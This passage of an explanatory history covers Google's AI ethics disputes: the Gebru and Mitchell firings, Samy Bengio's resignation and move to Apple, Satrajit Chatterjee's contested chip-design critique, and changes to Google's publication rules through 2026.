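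The changes were therefore likely to help some scientists much more than others. Someone working on faster training methods could expect less paperwork, but nearly everything the Ethical AI team studied was on the list of sensitive topics, so its papers were the least likely to escape extra vetting. A clear rule is still better than a confusing one, even for people whose work it restricts, because they can learn of an objection before they write the paper. Gebru learned of the objection to her paper after it had been approved.

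Dean also told the ethics researchers that they should offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said he did not expect them to invent new techniques, only to discuss existing ones. He had objected to the Stochastic Parrots paper on the same grounds in December, and he returned to that paper at the town hall. He said Google wanted research on subjects like the environmental impact of AI, but that it was a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" and ignore better figures.

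He was almost certainly referring to the emissions estimate that he and Patterson's group later found to be 88 times too high. If so, he knew roughly how large the error was before Bender and Gebru presented their paper in March, and two months before he and his co-authors published the correction. Gebru defended the citation and said it looked bad for Google to be so defensive about a paper that many of its peer institutions had cited. Mitchell said through a lawyer that she was disappointed by Dean's criticism. She had taken her name off the paper on the company's orders, and a version posted online in January listed a "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among its authors instead.

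Croak asked the staff to hold her "fully responsible" for turning the situation around, and warned that it would take time. By April, little had improved for the Ethical AI team. Its members told Bloomberg that they had no leaders and no direction, and that management had promised to replace Gebru and Mitchell "at some point". Hanna described the situation as a "holding pattern". In an internal poll of people who worked under Dean, approval of his record on diversity and inclusion had fallen by 27 percentage points in a year, to 62%. Some researchers on other responsible AI teams were more hopeful, but they declined to be quoted.

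### Bengio's email of 6 April

On Tuesday 6 April Bengio told his team that he was leaving and that his last day would be 28 April. He called the message one of the most difficult he could think of sending, according to NBC Boston, and wrote that he had decided to go "in order to pursue other exciting opportunities". He praised the team for improving the understanding of machine learning "and its impact on the world". He wrote that he had learned from them how difficult but important it was to organise a large group of researchers to promote ambitious long-term work, rigour, diversity and inclusion.

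He did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the disagreements that led to their departures. His remark about diversity and inclusion may have referred to them, but he had made a point of hiring women for years and might have written the same sentence even if Google had not fired anyone.

Colleagues treated Bengio's departure as a serious loss. Andrew Ng, an early member of Google Brain who by then ran a software company, told Reuters that Bengio had been "instrumental to moving forward AI technology and ethics". Sara Hooker, a researcher in the group, called it "a huge loss for Google" on Twitter. Nicolas Le Roux said that Bengio had created a space where everyone felt welcome. None of the three said publicly why Bengio had resigned.

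### Protest, lost responsibilities or a better job

People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the firings had influenced Bengio's decision to resign. This is the most direct evidence about his motives, but the sources were anonymous and he may have had other reasons too. Their account fits his conduct in December, when he publicly sided with Gebru against his own managers.

On the day Bengio resigned, Mitchell suggested why a protest resignation might come four months after Gebru's exit. In a tweet reproduced in Android Central's *Ex-Google AI manager heads to Apple after Timnit Gebru controversy*, she wrote that resignations were coming now because people had started interviewing soon after the firings and were only beginning to receive job offers. She was speaking of her former colleagues in general, but a senior manager's job search could easily take as long. Other employees who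 left over Gebru said so publicly, while Bengio, who had been willing to contradict his employer in December, gave no such reason in his farewell email in April and did not respond to Reuters. The email's silence is weak evidence against a protest, because a farewell to a team that is staying behind is an awkward place for an accusation.

There is less evidence that he left because Google had reduced his responsibilities. Grant and colleagues reported the reduction, and he resigned less than seven weeks after it. No source said that he resented it, and the loss was probably small in numbers. It may still have mattered to him, because Google had given the team he had publicly defended to someone else. The timing doesn't show whether he was responding to this or to Mitchell's firing, because the two happened on consecutive days.

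The "exciting opportunities" included a job at Apple, which said on Monday 3 May, five days after Bengio's last day at Google, that it had hired him. Apple declined to describe the job, but Dave and Nellis (2021) reported in *Apple hires ex-Google AI scientist who resigned after colleagues' firings* that two people familiar with the matter expected him to lead a new AI research unit under John Giannandrea, Apple's senior vice president for machine learning and AI strategy. Giannandrea had worked at Google for about eight years before moving to Apple in 2018. Companies rarely fill a post like that in five days, so Bengio was almost certainly talking to Apple before he left Google, and probably before he resigned.

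The Apple job was attractive in its own right. Bengio would build his own research group and apparently report directly to the executive in charge of AI, whereas at Google he had been one of several managers and had reported to Dean through Kacholia when the dispute began. After 14 years at one company, a person might accept such an offer without any grievance, but the offer does not explain why he was open to leaving that spring. None of the reports established whether he or Apple made the first approach.

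## What became of the people and of Google's publication rules, 2021 to 2026

Bengio did not cite the dispute as a reason for leaving, but other employees did. According to Simonite, several resigned publicly over Google's treatment of Gebru, including David Baker, a director who had worked there for 16 years. The organisers of the fairness conference that had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who studies the social effects of AI, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. When he applied for it in December 2020, he had considered the Ethical AI team a "strong example" of what researchers inside a company could do.

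This cost Google little money but damaged its standing with researchers. Dean admitted to CNET in May 2021 that the company had taken a real "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. His rating on diversity among his own staff had already fallen to 62%. Because he oversaw more than 3,000 people, the fall reflected the views of many more people than Gebru's friends, though the poll does not show how much of it was due to her exit. Google's commercial plans did not change. At its developer conference that May, it announced that large language models would play a larger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

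### The Ethical AI team under Croak

In April 2021 a Google spokesman responded to critics by telling Bloomberg that hundreds of people at the company worked on responsible AI. In May, Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200, which implies that it then had about 100. The two figures could both be right, because the "hundreds" probably included many people outside that staff. Tulsee Doshi, head of product in Croak's organisation, later explained that legal, policy and product staff worked on related problems elsewhere in the company, as did researchers who studied fairness in particular fields such as computer vision. But critics had mainly complained that Google's researchers could not publish freely, which hiring more researchers would not fix.

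It is also unclear whether the doubling happened. A year later, Google would not give Tech Brew a timetable or any figures for staff and funding, according to *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Croak said her teams were continuing to grow, but Alex Hanna, who had sent Pichai the team's demands in December 2020, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Hanna had left in February 2022 with Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, to join Gebru's new research institute. Including Gebru and Mitchell, at least four people had by then left the team of about a dozen.

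Croak's organisation, now called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, had little power over the rest of Google. Blake Lemoine, one of its engineers, whom Google had just put on paid leave, told Tech Brew that no product division had to ask for an ethics review. He said his colleagues had to persuade product managers that ethics would improve a product, and if they failed, the managers went ahead anyway. YouTube and Safe Search did ask for reviews, and Lemoine thought Google was moving in the right direction. Dylan Baker was less optimistic, and said there was a push for the team's work to be only research, without concrete changes to products. Mitchell had founded the team both to do research and to change products.

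Doshi said the reorganisation had helped by putting scattered teams under one set of leaders with common goals. She said the teams were building tools to produce model cards more automatically. Model cards were Mitchell and Gebru's best-known idea, and Google was still developing them after both had left.

Google Brain merged with DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, in April 2023, and Dean became Google's chief scientist. The responsible AI teams at first stayed in Google Research. In April 2024 Pichai moved them to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people who build the models. The move may have given them more chance to influence products, but it also put them in the awkward position of examining their own division's models.

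### The promised reform of publication review

The questionnaire that Google had promised its researchers, along with clearer rules, was due by the end of June 2021. Hanna worked at Google for seven months after that deadline and noticed no improvement. She described the approval process to Tech Brew as "really arduous" and "arbitrary", because what happened to a paper depended heavily on who reviewed it. If review was the main problem, she said, "it never really got resolved".

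Hanna was not a neutral source. She also worked on the subjects Google watched most closely, and researchers in other fields may have had an easier time. But Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the process. If it had delivered the questionnaire on time, it could have said so without harming itself and rebutted one of its best-known critics. The reform therefore probably came late or was too minor to publicize.

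### Satrajit Chatterjee and the chip-design paper

In March 2022 Google fired another researcher, Satrajit Chatterjee, after a dispute over a paper. Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager in Google Research, wanted to publish evidence against a scientific claim that Google had made in a paper Dean co-wrote.

The paper was about chip design. Engineers designing a chip have to decide where to put its large components, such as blocks of memory. A good layout keeps the wires short and uncrowded. Google's researchers trained a program to choose layouts by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program places one component at a time, receives a score for the finished layout, and learns to improve that score. In April 2020 the researchers announced that it could produce layouts "superhuman or comparable" to those of human experts in under six hours. They published a later version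 of the work in Nature in June 2021.

Chatterjee's team had to assess whether Google could sell the method. His account of what followed comes from a lawsuit filing, the *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), which gives only his side but quotes many emails from the time. In one email, he described a comparison of Google's method with two commercial programs on 20 chip blocks. Google's method won on 13, but its developers had used eight variants to get those wins and had adjusted them to individual blocks, while running the commercial programs on default settings. One of the commercial programs failed to finish a third of its runs, and the developers counted those failures as losses.

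If ten equally good programs competed and eight belonged to Google, Google would win about 16 of 20 blocks by chance. Variants of one method tend to succeed and fail together, so the real advantage of entering eight was probably smaller, but 13 wins are still weak evidence that the method was better.

Chatterjee's team also tested Google's method against simulated annealing, which engineers have used for decades. Annealing starts from a layout and makes random changes. At first it accepts many changes that make the layout worse, then fewer and fewer, so that it doesn't get stuck early on a mediocre solution. In March 2021 the team reported that the two methods did about equally well on most blocks, and that annealing was faster and did better on crowded ones. According to the complaint, a member of the team that had developed Google's method reproduced these results.

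In November 2020 Chatterjee had sent a memo about his doubts to six managers, including Bengio and Kacholia. In the emails that followed, Bengio accused him of "undermining" colleagues "behind their back". Kacholia endorsed a message from another vice president, Eli Collins, who described Chatterjee as "a skeptical researcher rationally worried" about overselling the work to a business partner. That same November, Kacholia ordered Gebru to retract her paper and Bengio took Gebru's side. Evidently neither manager treated all internal critics alike. But the few words quoted from Bengio concern Chatterjee's behaviour towards colleagues and do not show what Bengio thought of the results.

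Google submitted the chip paper to Nature in the same month. Chatterjee alleges in his complaint that it did so without its ordinary publication review. In a June 2021 email to Pichai, he had written only that there was "reason to believe" this. If he was right, Dean was a senior author of a paper that skipped the review a few weeks before Dean criticised Gebru for leaving reviewers one day.

Chatterjee and his colleagues wrote a paper on their own results, "Stronger Baselines", and on 1 November 2021 they asked for permission to publish it. It found that RePlAce, an academic program, produced layouts with 26% better wire length than Google's method while using about 100,000 times less computation. Jay Yagnik, a vice president, set up a committee to decide whether they could publish. Yagnik and the committee's chairman were both in Dean's chain of command, and Chatterjee objected that the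 committee was not independent.

On 23 March 2022 the committee refused permission. Chatterjee replied that he would take the matter to Pichai and the board of Google's parent, Alphabet. Google then fired him. The complaint dates the firing to 23 May, but this must be a mistake, since its first page shows that he filed the suit on 6 May. Bloomberg dates the firing to March, and it probably happened on the day the committee refused the paper.

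He got a fuller hearing than Gebru, with a committee, a meeting and almost five months of discussion. But the people who judged his paper worked under someone who had co-written the paper he was criticising. A scientific journal would normally regard that as a conflict of interest.

Google says it fired Chatterjee for how he treated his colleagues. In April 2021 it had given him a written warning for criticising another team's research in an "unprofessional tone", including "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". In the warning, Google said he had called the project a "train wreck" and a "tire fire", which he denies. The two researchers who led the project accused him of a campaign of misinformation. In court, Google called the dispute "a disagreement between scientists" about how to design chips, and therefore an internal matter.

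Frederick Chung, the California judge in the case, took the view that a complaint can be both an internal matter and a report of unlawful conduct. In a tentative ruling of 19 July 2023, described in Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023), he let the claims of retaliation and wrongful termination go forward. Google had earlier won the dismissal of other claims. The ruling is the latest known step in the case. It settled only that Chatterjee's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal claim, not whether Google had retaliated against him or whether the chip paper was misleading.

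Chatterjee's scientific criticisms have found support outside Google. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt Google's method and tested it on public chip designs against simulated annealing and other programs. They measured the results after a commercial tool had drawn in all the wires. On three of the designs, layouts from their version of Google's method needed 9% to 44% more wire than those from a leading commercial program. They also concluded that nobody had yet confirmed how well the method performs on larger designs, or that its pre-training works as described.

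The main disagreement is over pre-training, in which the program practises on other chips before it attempts a new one. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), the method's developers replied that the outside researchers had at first left out pre-training and used too little computing power. Cheng and colleagues took account of both objections in later tests, but without the private chip designs on which Google had trained its program. Google could largely settle the argument by publishing its own results on public designs, but has not done so. *Nature* investigated the original paper and added a note on the method in 2024, but did not retract the paper.

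Chatterjee therefore had a serious scientific case, and readers of the Nature paper would have benefited from seeing it in 2022. His case does not establish fraud, which would require Google's researchers to have known that their claims were false. His critique deserved publication without proof of fraud, but his accusation of fraud made it easier for Google to treat a scientific objection as misconduct.

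### Protecting a reputation and protecting a lead

Google might restrict a paper because it could make the company look bad or because it could help competitors. Before 2023, the known cases mostly involved the first reason, as when Google's lawyers asked Carlini to replace "dangers" with "risks". Concern about competitors applies to flattering papers as much as critical ones. Softer wording can protect Google's reputation, but it doesn't keep a technique from rivals. Delay can help with that, because a technique may be worth little to a rival after six months, though an embarrassing result will still be embarrassing.

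Chatterjee's paper threatened Google's reputation, and money was also at stake. He alleges that Google was negotiating a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with a maker of chip-design software, and that the supposed superiority of Google's own method helped it in the talks. The only useful thing a competitor could have learned from "Stronger Baselines" was that Google's method was less of a threat than it had seemed.

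Concern about competitors grew much stronger after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told his researchers that February to hold back their work, and that Google would share papers only after turning the research into products. This was a large change for a group that had built its reputation by publishing openly. It affected the engineers who invented new techniques at least as much as it affected ethicists.

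In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. A person close to the laboratory said it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the rules kept researchers from spending time on work it would never approve. Those limits were plainly commercial, but an employee also told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini, its main language model, was less capable or less safe than rivals. Competitors could have learned most of this by testing Gemini themselves, so DeepMind was more likely protecting its reputation. Google had added commercial restrictions to its older ones on papers that could harm its reputation.

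Commercial pressure had not eased by 2026. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in August the laboratory was behind OpenAI and Anthropic and had repeatedly missed its release dates. A company in that position has good reason to keep its discoveries secret, but it also has a reason to let researchers publish, because it needs to keep them, and several prominent ones had just left. The employees who spoke to Nolan blamed the departures on better offers, burnout and frustration at being behind, and did not mention publication rules.

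### Bengio, Gebru, Mitchell and Dean

Bengio stayed at Apple, where in 2026 he was senior director of AI and machine-learning research. Since 2024 he has also been an adjunct professor at EPFL, the Swiss technical university where he worked before he joined Google.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after her exit, to give researchers like her an alternative to working at technology companies or on military-funded projects. Before joining Google, she had argued to a sceptical friend that she could nudge the company in a better direction. She told Simonite in 2021 that the friend had been right to doubt it.

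Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and datasets, and became its chief ethics scientist.

Dean remained at Google for more than five years after the dispute. On 5 August 2026 the company announced that he was leaving, after 27 years, to found a start-up called Discovery Loop with three colleagues. It plans to use AI for scientific research in several fields, including chip design. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind the same day, but a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* said the two moves were unconnected. By then some dissenting employees saw Dean as a possible ally. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned that June over Google's contract with the Pentagon, had tried to enlist his help against it. Neither Axios nor Nolan linked Dean's departure to the events of 2020 and 2021.
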